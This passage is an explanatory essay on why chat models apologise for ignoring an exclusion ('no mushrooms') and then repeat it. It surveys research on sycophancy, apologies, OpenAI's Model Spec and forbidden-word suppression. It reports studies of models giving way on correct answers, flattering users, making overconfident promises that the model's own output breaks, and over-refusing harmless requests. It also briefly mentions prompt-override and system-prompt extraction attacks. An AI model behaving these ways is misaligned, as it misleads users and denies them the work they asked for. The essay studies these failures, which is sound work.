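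The abstract of the *Nature* paper gives a much larger effect, with error rates 10 to 30 points higher in the warm models. The paper doesn't explain why this range differs from the 7.43 points. The lower figure is the better guide for a plain request, because it is the average across all five models for questions with nothing added. Under those conditions, the increase was below 10 points on all four tests. The larger gaps appear in the paper's charts for individual models, when the user also expresses feelings and a false belief.

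### Whether warmth itself was to blame

Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers looked for explanations other than warmth. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical problems, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. They wrote shorter answers, and shorter answers contained slightly more errors, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

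In the most informative control, the researchers rewrote the same conversations to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral, and trained cold versions of Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. They made consistently fewer errors than the warm models, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), tried this on only two models, so adding GPT-4o makes the control more convincing.

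The harm therefore came from something about the warm rewrites and not from the extra training itself. Warmth is the obvious candidate, though the researchers concede that the warm and cold rewrites may differ in other ways. For example, the cold replies were also meant to be concise and direct, and those qualities could improve accuracy on their own.

Finally, the researchers tested three of the original models without retraining them, asking for warmth in the system prompt with the same instructions that had guided the rewrites. The effects were smaller than those of training and varied more between models and tests. The largest drops in performance, 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b, came when the user stated a false belief. A company that puts "be warm" in a system prompt may therefore lose some accuracy, but probably less than it would from warmth training.

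### From wrong facts to forbidden foods

The *Nature* study is good general evidence for the claim that politeness overrides an instruction. It varied how warm the models were, kept the questions the same, and found that the content of the warmer models' answers was worse. But Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test whether models leave out what a user asks them to. Their models answered factual questions in at most 300 tokens, and never had to plan a week of meals without a particular food or write a second version after a complaint.

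The larger effects apply least to the mushroom exchange, because they occurred when users stated false beliefs, which a warm model that agrees too readily will endorse. There, a model that agrees with the user reaches the right conclusion about the soup. The 7.43-point effect is more relevant because it arose without any added opinion for the model to agree with. But the warm models did not get noticeably worse at mathematics, and solving a mathematical problem also means respecting the conditions in the question. Only a test with exclusions could settle whether keeping mushrooms off a menu is more like recalling a medical fact or doing a sum.

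The study also did not use RLHF to make the models warmer. It shows that training a model to imitate warm replies can reduce its accuracy. The worked example describes a different mechanism, in which inattentive raters reward an apology more than a correct menu. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that raters who prefer warmth to correctness may be one reason for the trade-off, but they did not test this. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on comparisons of revised diet plans, using raters who check every meal for one copy and raters who do not for the other, and then count the mushrooms in each copy's plans.

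## Why an apology can come without a correction

Training explains why a model apologises, but not how it can apologise for suggesting mushroom soup and then offer mushroom risotto in the same message. A person who did this would seem to be acting in bad faith, because people expect an apology to commit the speaker to something.

In 1971, the sociologist Erving Goffman described an apology as a gesture that splits a person into a part that committed the offence and a part that sides with the broken rule. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson based their 1987 theory of politeness on "face", the standing that people want others to respect. An offence threatens the other person's face, and an apology offers redress. In these two accounts taken together, a person making a full apology admits fault, expresses regret and commits to acting differently.

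The second mushroom reply contains the words for an admission, regret and a commitment. The admission is accurate. Readers can't verify the regret from the reply, but they can see that the commitment was broken, because Thursday's dinner includes mushrooms.

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue in *Chatbot apologies*, the source of the DuckDuckGo exchange, that chatbots can't really apologise. They think an apology is an act and not just a statement, and that it takes intentions, first-person attitudes and moral standing, which chatbots lack. In their view, a chatbot's apology is at most a rote one, like the recorded message a bank plays to callers on hold. Whether or not they are right, a model with no inner life could still keep its promise to leave the mushrooms out of the diet plan. Magnus and colleagues also allow that a better chatbot might credibly signal that it will avoid similar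 errors.

Goffman also held that apologies should be proportional to the offence. *Constructing apologies* (Heritage, Raymond and Drew, 2019) shows people adjusting their apologies to fit the offence, sometimes in mid-sentence. In one recorded phone call, a man apologised for being vague about whether a delivery had included two plants. He seemed to start saying "I'm sorry" and then shortened it to "sorry". An earlier statistical study by two of the researchers had found only mixed support for Goffman's principle. Still, the form of an apology can reveal how serious the speaker thinks the fault was.

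### "The Polite Liar"

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that RLHF trains models to give courteous answers without caring whether they are true, even though nobody intends to deceive. The paper borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit. A liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care what is true as long as the words make the right impression. Raters prefer fluent, complete and polite answers and mark down hesitation, so in DeVilling's view the model is rewarded for the impression it makes, and truth has no influence on the reward.

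One of the paper's transcripts shows a model without a clock giving the time in Tokyo as 3:47 PM. When the user questioned this, the model said "You're absolutely right", apologised, and admitted it had no access to real-time data. DeVilling wants training to reward models for matching the confidence of their wording to their evidence. By that standard, "I'll make sure the new plan has no mushrooms" is overconfident, because the model writes it before writing the plan.

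Magnus and colleagues object that Frankfurt's charge does not fit apologies, which can be sincere or insincere but not true or false. Their objection applies to only part of the mushroom reply. "I'm sorry about that" is neither true nor false, but it comes between a true acknowledgement and an assurance that the plan makes false.

A stronger objection is that the reward does depend on the truth to some extent. DeVilling presents a conceptual argument and no new data, but Shapira and colleagues scored replies with real reward models. On most questions, corrections scored higher than replies that agreed with the user's false answer. "Indifference" is therefore too strong a word. A weaker version of the argument still holds, because raters who seldom check the menu can reward the apology far more than the correction.

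### Why the apology is easier than the correction

In the Tokyo transcript, the model apologised and corrected itself by withdrawing the time, which took a sentence or two. Correcting a diet plan takes much more work.

A model can produce the apology from the complaint alone. Magnus and colleagues opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by claiming that an earlier wrong answer had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry, described how frustrating the loss must be, and asked what the topic had been. It could not have examined the earlier answer, because the conversation didn't contain one. Even a detailed apology is weak evidence that the model examined its mistake. In the mushroom reply, the model could find the facts about the soup in the complaint and the exclusion in the original request.

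The model can write a perfect apology without working out a new meal plan. To correct the plan, it has to choose new dishes and keep mushrooms out of every meal. If the plan has 21 meals and each independently has a 99% chance of containing no mushrooms, the whole plan has only an 81% chance of containing none (0.99 to the 21st power).

*Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) describes a system in which a very small model writes the opening of a reply and a larger one continues it. The designers explicitly instruct the larger model how to recover from a bad opening, for instance by starting with the word "Correction:", rather than relying on it to recover by default. An ordinary chat model writes both parts itself, but the design shows that a fluent opening doesn't require a plan for the rest. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of which apologies users prefer, also separates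 the apology from the repair. It compares rote, explanatory and empathic apologies for the same chatbot mistakes, each with an identical repair attached.

An apology is evidence of a correction only to the extent that the model apologises more often when it has made one. If it apologises after 95% of complaints about mushrooms in a meal plan, whether or not it then removes them, the apology shouldn't change whether the user expects mushrooms in the next plan. But an apology may restore goodwill even without a correction. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's apologies were the strongest positive predictor that a student would stay engaged, while demonstrably wrong or contradictory answers predicted that a student would disengage. These correlations fit that idea but don't prove it.

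### Fourteen models under challenge

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, University of Edinburgh, 2026) is the largest test of whether models change their answers when they apologise. The researchers wrote 210 questions on health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history, divided equally among requests for facts, explanations and advice. Each model answered each question once, and the researchers then challenged that same answer in different ways. Some challenges disputed the claim, while others attacked its evidence, the model's competence or the model's right to give advice. Each challenge had a mild, a medium and a strong wording, ranging from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false".

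This gave 2,310 scenarios, and 14 models produced 32,340 replies to them. A language model labelled every reply. In a sample of 320, its labels matched a human expert's 97% of the time on whether the reply contained an apology, but only 71% of the time on whether the tested model had kept, softened, dropped or replaced its claim. Two human experts agreed with each other about as often on the second question.

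The models apologised to, praised or agreed with the user in 85% of replies and openly pushed back in 2.3%. Yet they kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18.4%, dropped it in 15.1% and replaced it in 1.5%.

An explicit apology appeared in 33% of replies. Of these, 58.7% kept the original claim, compared with 68.1% of the others. Apologies accompanied changes slightly more often than chance would predict, but the association was very weak (0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1). Overall, 35% of replies changed the claim in some way, compared with about 41% of those that apologised.

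Apologies also became more common as the challenges grew stronger, rising from 22.5% of replies to mild challenges to 33.1% for medium and 42.4% for strong ones. Alnasser and colleagues report no corresponding rise in revised claims. Since the first answer, and any error in it, was the same each time, the apologies varied with the force of the complaint and not the size of the error. People also apologise more when a complaint is angrier, since anger suggests that the offence was serious, but they can look back at what they did as well.

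Individual models differ widely from the averages. Grok 4.1, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 72B kept their claim in more than 85% of their apologetic replies. Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B backed away from theirs in more than half. Neither size nor general capability explains the pattern.

The 58.7% does not measure how often a model apologises and then repeats a forbidden food. The researchers challenged answers whether or not they were right, and about 96% of the first answers to the factual questions were correct, so keeping the claim was usually right. One model replied, "You are right! The Berlin Wall fell in 1989. My apologies for the error." The date is correct, so the model was wrong to apologise. In the mushroom exchange, by contrast, the user was right that the menu contained a mistake.

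A model might change its content more readily when the user points to a clear error. The Edinburgh study can't show whether this is true, because it has no cases where a model included something it had been asked to leave out. Its conversations also ended after one challenge, and none involved rewriting a long text. The weak link it found between apologising and changing the answer is still relevant, because it held across several kinds of question and most of the models.

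### When the model really was wrong

Another study, *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude*, did include genuine mistakes. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) studied "repair", the linguists' term for how speakers fix trouble in a conversation. They gave five models 2,511 maths problems with known answers and 2,600 with no valid answer, such as one involving rows with minus six crayons in each. They tested three alternative follow-ups to every response: "Are you sure?", the same question with the model's answer repeated in it, and a suggestion that the answer should be 36, which was never correct.

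GPT-4o and Microsoft's Phi-4 mostly kept their mistakes. On the problems without a valid answer, GPT-4o repeated its original wrong response in 73–77% of cases and Phi-4 in 77–92%, depending on the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a DeepSeek model changed their answers more often. With the two prompts that offered no alternative, Claude corrected itself in roughly 34–46% of cases. When the user suggested 36 as the answer, it did so in only 13%, and it often moved to a new wrong answer.

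Before the user intervened, Claude had mentioned a problem with the question in about 70% of its wrong answers to the unanswerable problems, and GPT-4o in about 60%, but both gave an answer anyway. These figures are rough because the program that counted the mentions was only 75% accurate. The pattern resembles the mushroom reply, in which the model describes its mistake accurately and then immediately repeats it. However, Lachenmaier and colleagues did not count apologies, and "Are you sure?" gives a model much less information than a complaint that names the soup.

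Making the correction as easy as possible helps show whether a model acts on its apology. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues did this in *From Apology to Action* (2026) with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They told two copies of a model how the last round had supposedly gone and asked each whether it wanted to apologise. They then showed both copies the apologies and asked each to choose between two options for its next move.

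After apologising for defecting against a cooperative partner, GPT-5.5 cooperated about 96% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 99%. Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated 73% of the time if it had apologised and 41% if it hadn't, so its apologies helped predict cooperation. Mistral Large 3 cooperated in only 48% of rounds after apologising for defecting against a cooperative partner. When both players had defected, Mistral cooperated 49% of the time after apologising and 94% without an apology.

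An apology can therefore be a good guide to what one model does next but misleading for another. Ufeoshi and colleagues let the models decide when to apologise, so the experiment can't show that apologising caused any of the cooperation. But GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always followed through when that took a single choice. If such models still put mushrooms in a revised plan, it is more likely because rewriting the plan is difficult than because they generally apologise and carry on as before.

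### Giving way on a correct answer

Models also make the opposite mistake. In an example from Alnasser and colleagues, a model correctly names London as the capital of the UK. The user calls this completely false, and the model agrees, apologises and changes its answer to Edinburgh. They also cite an earlier experiment in which models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when asked only "are you sure?". In the repair study, the DeepSeek model abandoned between 31% and 43% of its correct answers to the solvable problems, depending on the prompt.

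The same polite opening can lead to any of four outcomes:

| | The model keeps its content | The model changes its content |
|---|---|---|
| The complaint is right | Apology without correction: mushrooms again on Thursday | Correction: a plan without mushrooms |
| The complaint is wrong | Needless apology: the Berlin Wall still fell in 1989 | Giving way: the capital becomes Edinburgh |

"You're right, I'm sorry" fits all four because the complaint is enough to prompt it. The rest of the reply depends on other factors, such as how strongly the model favours its first answer and whether the user has suggested a replacement. A model can also apologise and withdraw its answer without replacing it. In the Edinburgh study, models referred the user to an outside authority such as a doctor in 57% of replies about health advice. A model that responded this way to a complaint about a diet plan would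 leave out the mushrooms but wouldn't provide a new plan.

This contrast is a problem for the claim that politeness overrides the instruction. A model that gave way to every objection would get London wrong, but it would leave out the mushrooms, so being too agreeable can't by itself explain why they reappeared in the risotto. If politeness is to blame, it must cause the error in some other way.

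## Courtesy rules in the system prompt

A courtesy rule in the system prompt doesn't require a model to ignore a user's exclusion, even if the developer trained the model to rank the company's instructions above the user's, as some do. In a diet app, the courtesy rule would then outrank "no mushrooms", but the ranking only matters when the model can't follow both instructions, and a courteous reply can easily contain a plan without mushrooms.

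### What companies ask for

Meta released Llama 2, an openly available model, in July 2023 with a default system prompt. In the prompt, Meta described the model as a "helpful, respectful and honest assistant", asked for answers that were "positive in nature", and told the model to explain when a question made no sense instead of answering incorrectly. The prompt had no rule about complaints or apologies. Meta soon dropped this default because the model was refusing too many harmless requests.

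Some later prompts limit politeness. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, and in the May 2025 prompt it told Claude 4 not to begin by praising the user's question. In January 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI updated the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant, a ChatGPT model, to make it more conversational and better at adapting its tone. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI changed the model again to make it sound more measured. Users could also adjust the warmth of ChatGPT's replies in its settings.

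OpenAI describes the tone it wants in more detail in the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI trains its models to follow the principles in the Spec, which is separate from the system prompt. A system prompt can then adjust some of those principles. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asked for a courteous tone by default, like a colleague's rather than a close friend's, and for warmth that doesn't become saccharine.

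The same version also told the model to apologise only once per context and to avoid repeating large parts of the user's request. If it made a significant error, it was to acknowledge the error immediately and then correct it or ask how to proceed. Under these rules, the model should answer the mushroom complaint with one short apology and a plan without mushrooms.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company reorganised the guidance around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. The company also removed most of the detailed style rules. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that it did so because style should follow each user's preferences, as shown by the user's comments and the context. In *OpenAI Updates Its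 Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice.

### The levels of authority

OpenAI gives every rule in the Spec, and every message in a conversation, a level of authority. It also divides what people usually call the system prompt into two kinds of message. Text that OpenAI adds is a system message, while text from a company that builds on OpenAI's models, such as the maker of a diet app, is a developer message. These were the levels in October 2025, from highest to lowest:

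| Level | Where the instructions come from | What can override them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec and OpenAI's detailed policies | Nothing in the conversation | Follow all applicable instructions |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or a system message | Root rules; OpenAI's system messages can also change the defaults | Rules that vary with the user's age |
| Developer | The company that builds the app, plus some defaults in the Spec | Root and system instructions | "Apologise whenever a customer reports a problem" (invented) |
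| User | The person typing, plus some defaults in the Spec | Higher instructions; users can also change the defaults explicitly | "No mushrooms"; the defaults to avoid factual errors and to be optimistic |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec | Any of the above, including hints in the context | Be courteous; be warm; apologise once |

OpenAI's default courtesy ranks below a user's request. OpenAI's *Our approach to the model spec* gives the example of a user who asks to be roasted. The model should generally do so, even though a default tells it not to be abusive. A tone rule outranks the user only if OpenAI or a developer has put it in a higher-ranking message.

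The model's own earlier replies have no authority. The soup in the first plan is not an instruction to serve mushrooms again, and the model's promise to leave them out gives no extra authority to the user's request. The earlier replies may still influence what the model writes.

The names and number of levels have changed over time. In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) listed platform, developer, user and guideline levels, and placed its own system messages at the platform level. That September it renamed the top level "root" and put a separate system level below it. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the October 2026 version updates the rules for resolving conflicts but keeps the basic arrangement. Developers direct their applications within OpenAI's limits, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

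The levels describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The company acknowledged in 2025 that its models did not yet fully reflect the Spec, and said the same about the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. A model can therefore break an exclusion that the Spec clearly requires it to follow.

### Why the ranking does not explain the mushrooms

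In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI says a model should start with every instruction that might be relevant, then discard those that don't apply. The model should discard an instruction if it conflicts with the wording or intent of a higher-level one, if a later message at the same level replaces it, or if it looks like a mistake, for example because the user seems to have left out a "not". The model can also set aside an instruction it isn't able to follow, but it should then tell the user.

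"No mushrooms" passes all of these tests. It doesn't conflict with a diet app's courtesy rule, and a company that wants its assistant to be polite to customers presumably also wants them to get the food they asked for. The exclusion doesn't look like a slip, and the user's complaint reinforces it. A modern chat model can write a menu without mushrooms, even if it sometimes fails. A model that followed the procedure perfectly would leave the mushrooms out whether the courtesy rule ranked above or below the exclusion.

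The ranking could explain the risotto if the system prompt contained a hidden rule about food. Suppose a meal-kit company tells its assistant to recommend only this week's recipes, and the only vegetarian dinners among them contain mushrooms. Because of that rule, the assistant couldn't recommend a vegetarian dinner without mushrooms, whether it was polite or rude. To a user who couldn't see the rule, a polite assistant would seem to keep ignoring the request.

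OpenAI's examples of conflicts between developers and users mostly involve this kind of rule. In one, a shop tells its assistant not to promote competitors, and a customer asks to buy a competitor's product. In another, a developer tells a maths tutor to give only hints, and a student demands the full solution. The meal-kit assistant should obey the company in such a conflict, but it should tell the user that it can't offer a suitable dinner instead of apologising and offering the risotto anyway.

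### Experiments on conflicting instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024) describes how to train a model to rank instructions. The OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on examples in which a lower-ranking instruction either fitted the system prompt or clashed with it. If the system prompt makes the model a car salesman, the model should comply with a user's request to speak Spanish, which fits the prompt, but not with a command to ignore the prompt and sell a car for a dollar.

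The training made GPT-3.5 much more resistant to attacks, including attempts to extract its system prompt, but also more likely to refuse some harmless requests. This over-caution could make a model refuse to write a diet plan, but it wouldn't explain why a plan includes mushrooms after the user asked for none. "No mushrooms" resembles the request for Spanish, which this method teaches a model to follow.

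*Control Illusion* (Geng et al., 2025) tests how reliably models rank instructions. Geng and colleagues gave six models pairs of conflicting formatting instructions, such as writing in capitals and writing in lower case. They put one instruction in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, and a program could check which one the model had obeyed. The models did not reliably favour the system prompt, even in these simple conflicts. They tended to prefer certain kinds of instruction wherever these appeared, and appeals to authority or expertise affected them more than whether an instruction was in the system prompt or the user's message.

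If a system prompt often fails to override a conflicting user instruction, it is a poor explanation for a failure where there was no conflict. But models also follow some kinds of instruction more than others, so a model might give more weight to instructions about tone than to exclusions, whichever message contained them. Neither team tested this, because neither set a courtesy rule against a rule about what to leave out.

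A researcher could test whether the position of the instructions matters by putting the courtesy rule in the system prompt and "no mushrooms" in the user's message, then swapping them. If the swap greatly reduced the number of meal plans with mushrooms, position would matter. If it made no difference, the researcher could remove the courtesy rule to see whether the rule has any effect.

### Where a courtesy rule can interfere

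A courtesy rule conflicts with the user's instruction when the user tells the model to stop apologising. If a diet app requires an apology for every reported problem, the model can't obey both the app and the user the next time the user reports one. OpenAI's ranking puts the app's rule first, unless the model infers that the app's company would prefer to respect the user's wishes. If only OpenAI's defaults applied, the user's instruction would take priority.

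In the app, politeness would then override an instruction, as the claim says. The ranking behind this result is documented, but the idea that it explains why any particular model keeps apologising is conjecture. A model could also keep apologising out of habit, with no such rule in its prompt. In either case, the conflict is only about the apology, so the model could still remove the mushrooms.

A rule to stay positive might discourage the model from admitting that it can't meet a request. For example, it is hard to plan a week of high-protein meals for someone who rules out all animal products, soya, nuts, beans and gluten. The honest reply may be that the user will have to relax one of these requirements. A model told to sound upbeat might promise the plan anyway and then include tofu, which is made from soya.

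The October 2025 Spec favours the honest reply. Optimism is only a user-level default, while the requirement to tell the user when an instruction can't be met is part of a root-level rule. OpenAI also ranks a confident wrong answer as the worst outcome, worse than giving no answer. In one of its examples, a user wants a non-rhyming poem with exactly 9 or 13 syllables per line. If the model is very unsure of its count, it should suggest that the user double-check, and omitting this warning breaks the rules. By the same standard, a model that is unsure about a diet plan shouldn't promise that the plan contains no mushrooms.

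OpenAI has since put more emphasis on this kind of honesty. In August 2026 it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", and honesty and transparency are among the five values in the October version. But it doesn't want models to give up too easily. In another example from 2025, a model breaks the rules by telling the user that a maths problem is too hard for it. A model therefore has to judge how likely it is to fail, and may overpromise simply because it misjudges this.

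A rule to stay positive might make models hide their failures to meet a user's requirements, but this is conjecture. The closest evidence comes from Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that asking for warmth in the system prompt can reduce accuracy, but they didn't test requests that a model can't fulfil.

A rule to acknowledge every request can make the model name the forbidden food again. A diet app might tell its assistant to repeat each complaint back to the customer before acting on it, as call-centre staff often do. The second reply in the mushroom exchange does something similar, using the word "mushrooms" twice before the plan begins. These extra mentions may make the food more likely to return in revised diet plans, but this is conjecture. The user's request has already put the word in the context, so the acknowledgement can at most add to any effect the request has.

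OpenAI's 2025 rules discouraged this kind of repetition, though their stated aim was to save time, not to keep out things the user had asked the model to omit. In an example about spoken conversation, a user mentions walking the dog. The model should say it hopes the dog is having a great day, without first repeating that the user is walking it.

Another example, about honesty, shows how a model can acknowledge an exclusion without naming what it excludes. A developer has banned the word "delve", and a user asks whether the model is allowed to use it. The approved reply is "Nope, I can't say that word." A diet assistant could similarly write, "You're right, I'm sorry. I've replaced Thursday's dinner." This is just as polite, but it doesn't show the user whether the model has understood which food to leave out.

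## Why naming a forbidden item can bring it back

A user who asks for a diet plan without mushrooms usually has to write the word "mushrooms". This puts the word into the context, which can make it more likely to appear in the reply, even though the instruction is to avoid the food. When this effect outweighs the effect of the instruction, the exclusion can fail in the first answer, before the user has complained or the model has apologised.

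### What a mention does without a ban

In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured how merely mentioning a word affects a language model's answer. They asked models questions such as what colour mangoes are on the inside, preceded by something irrelevant, such as a fact about bananas, a fact about the capital of Canada, or a single random word like "Promotion". In every case, the model became more likely to answer with the word it had just read, an effect the researchers call contextual entrainment. The words typically started with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and a mention could make them 10 to 100 times more likely.

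Even if mentioning a word makes it a hundred times more likely, a word that started at 1 in 100,000 reaches only 1 in 1,000, so a model is still very unlikely to write that mangoes are "Promotion" on the inside. A mention makes a practical difference mainly for words that were already plausible, such as "mushrooms" in a dinner menu.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found the same effect for whole sentences in 26 models from seven families. The effect mostly shrank as models grew, but slowly. They also compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. Without distracting text, both versions of Llama 3.1 8B answered about 79% of the factual questions correctly. When a false statement such as "Tokyo is part of France" came before the question, accuracy fell to 22.4% for the base model and 55.3% for the instruction-tuned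 one. Part of that fall may come from the models treating the statement as information, not just repeating its words.

The text before the question misled base models more than it misled the assistants. Base models have had no training in politeness, so such training can't be the original source of this tendency.

### Semantic pressure

Unlike the experiments above, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) studied what happens when a user tells a model to avoid a word. Its central quantity is semantic pressure (P0), the probability that the model would produce a word if the user had not forbidden it. If a model would complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" 95 times in 100, the pressure on "Paris" is 0.95.

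Rana used 2,500 prompts that each called for one word. Some were idioms ("A bird in the hand is worth two in the"), some were facts or common knowledge, and others were creative prompts that allowed several answers. Rana calculated the pressure by adding the probabilities of the word's different spellings, such as "Paris", "PARIS" and "Paris" with a full stop. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then answered each prompt 16 times with an instruction not to use the word, which gave 40,000 answers.

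The model broke the exclusion in about 5% of answers when the pressure was low and 44% when it was high. In the current version of the paper, from November 2026, Rana summarises the relationship in a formula:

probability of a violation = sigmoid(−2.95 + 2.76 × P0)

The sigmoid is the same function that the Bradley–Terry model uses to turn the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one response to the other. Here it gives the probability that the chat model breaks the exclusion. For a word with a pressure of 0.1, the sum in the brackets is −2.67, so the chat model would break the exclusion about 6% of the time. For a word with a pressure of 0.9, the sum is −0.47, and the figure rises to about 39%.

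The instruction reduces the rate from 10% to 6% for the first word and from 90% to 39% for the second. A user who sees only the second result might conclude that the model ignores exclusions, even though the instruction prevented more than half of the violations for that word.

The formula never predicts a violation rate below about 5%, even for a word that the model would otherwise never use. Taken literally, this means that forbidding lupin could put it into answers that would not have contained it. The formula alone can't establish that, because it is a smooth curve fitted to prompts at every level of pressure and may fit badly at the ends. But Rana also found that, at low pressure, the instruction had raised the word's probability in the cases that failed.

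The formula is hard to apply to a menu because the pressure changes with every word. When the model starts to write Thursday's dinner, it could choose from hundreds of dishes, and mushrooms may be fairly unlikely. Once it has written "cream of", only a few soups are left, so the pressure on "mushroom" is much higher. The model can most easily avoid mushrooms a few words before it would name them. Rana's one-word answers don't test this kind of planning.

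### Where the suppression fails

A language model processes text through a sequence of layers, each of which adjusts the model's internal state. Within each layer, attention brings in information from other words in the context, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The state after the last layer determines the probability of every possible next word.

Researchers can also convert the model's state after an earlier layer into word probabilities, as if the model had stopped there. This technique, called the logit lens, shows roughly at which layers the forbidden word becomes more or less likely. Rana used it with a second method that measures how much each part of a layer raises or lowers the word's score. Successes and failures diverged in layers 22 to 27, the last six. In failures, the feed-forward networks raised the forbidden word's score more than in successes,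 and attention lowered it less.

Rana also copied internal states between runs with and without the instruction, and confirmed that these late layers carry the instruction's effect.

High pressure makes failure more likely, but something else must also affect whether an exclusion works. Among prompts with similar pressure, the instruction lowered the forbidden word's probability by 0.63 less in failures than in successes. To illustrate with invented starting figures, suppose the instruction cut a word's probability from 0.90 to 0.10 when the model obeyed. A cut smaller by 0.63 would leave it at 0.73, so the model would probably still say the word.

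### How often naming is to blame

One possible explanation is priming, in which mentioning a word in an instruction makes the model more likely to use it. The first version of Rana's paper, from January 2026, attributed 87.5% of violations (441 of 504) to priming and called naming the forbidden word the primary risk factor. The current version withdraws most of that claim.

The January version counted a violation as priming if it showed either of two signs. In the first, the model gave more attention to the forbidden word in the instruction than to the words "do not". For example, Rana told the model not to use "book" and asked it to complete the idiom "By the". The model answered "book", and its attention to that word in the instruction was almost three times its attention to the negation.

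The current version reports that the attention sign appears in 90% of the cases where the model failed to leave the item out and 93% of the cases where it obeyed. Because the sign is slightly more common when the exclusion works, it can't explain why the exclusion fails.

The second sign, that the instruction had raised the word's probability, does distinguish the two groups, since it appeared in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. Naming the word may well have contributed to that 27% of failures. In the other 73% of failures, the instruction did not raise the word's probability, and Rana now describes most failures as suppression that never takes effect in the final layers.

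The January version also contained an impossible example, in which an instruction lowered the probability of "Real", Brazil's currency, by 0.92 and left it at 0.82. That would require a starting probability of 1.74. The current version is more convincing, but it is still one author's study of one small model. Rana acknowledged in January that larger models and longer answers might behave differently. The study also does not rule out politeness as an influence, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was itself trained as an assistant. It does show that exclusions can fail in a single exchange with no complaint or apology.

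### A word game with forbidden clues

If naming a word usually backfired, a list of forbidden words would make a model use them more. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, tested such lists with the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using the most obvious clues. Using 194 cards from an Italian edition, they asked two open models for short descriptions, first with a prompt that didn't mention the forbidden words and then with one that banned them and any word with the same root.

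| Model | Descriptions that kept the rules without a ban | Descriptions that kept the rules with a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 34.0% | 91.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, answering directly | 24.7% | 72.2% |

When gpt-oss-20b reasoned before answering, it kept the rules in 97.4% of descriptions with the ban.

In this game, the benefit of forbidding the words was much larger than any harm from naming them. The words on a Taboo card are also under high pressure, because the game's makers choose words that players would naturally use. The results were better than in Rana's experiment, perhaps because the task allows more answers. A player who can't say "milk" can describe a cow in many other ways, while someone completing a well-known idiom has only one good answer. A diet plan is more like Taboo in this respect, since thousands of dinners contain no mushrooms.

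Candussio and colleagues also tried leaving the list of forbidden words out of Gemma's prompt and instead pushing the model's internal state away from patterns associated with those words. Only about 56% of the resulting descriptions followed the rules. This method also differs from a written request in other ways, so it doesn't isolate the effect of naming. But it shows that leaving a word out of the prompt does not guarantee a better result.

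### Two studies of the white bear

In 1987, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues reported that people who try not to think of a white bear can end up thinking of it more. Two recent papers look for a similar effect in language models and seem to reach contradictory conclusions.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) report in *Don't Think of the White Bear* that a ban makes a model more likely to produce the forbidden word. They gave nine open models prompts such as "Write about animals on a farm. Do not mention sheep." They then added up to 1,024 tokens of other text and, instead of having the models write complete answers, measured the probability that the next word would be the forbidden one. The forbidden word was more probable soon after the ban than after the longest stretches of text, a difference they call ironic rebound. It was strongest when the added text was about the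 same topic. One exception, GPT-OSS-20B, showed little or no rebound.

Mann and colleagues charted the rebound by comparing a recent ban with a distant one, assuming that the distant ban had little effect left after so much text. But the effect of mentioning the word may also have faded by then. "Sheep" might be more probable just after any sentence about sheep, whether or not the sentence forbids the word. The experiment included matching prompts without the ban, which would make a better baseline. The results are good evidence that distance matters, but weaker evidence that the ban backfires.

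In a separate test on Llama 3 8B Instruct, they switched off individual attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer. The early layers tended to suppress the forbidden word, while some heads in the middle layers made it more likely. From about layer 20 onwards, the heads had little effect. This seems to disagree with Rana, who found the important differences in the last layers of Qwen. The two models may work differently. The methods also differ. Switching off attention heads can't measure what the feed-forward networks contribute, and Rana found that these networks push towards the forbidden word.

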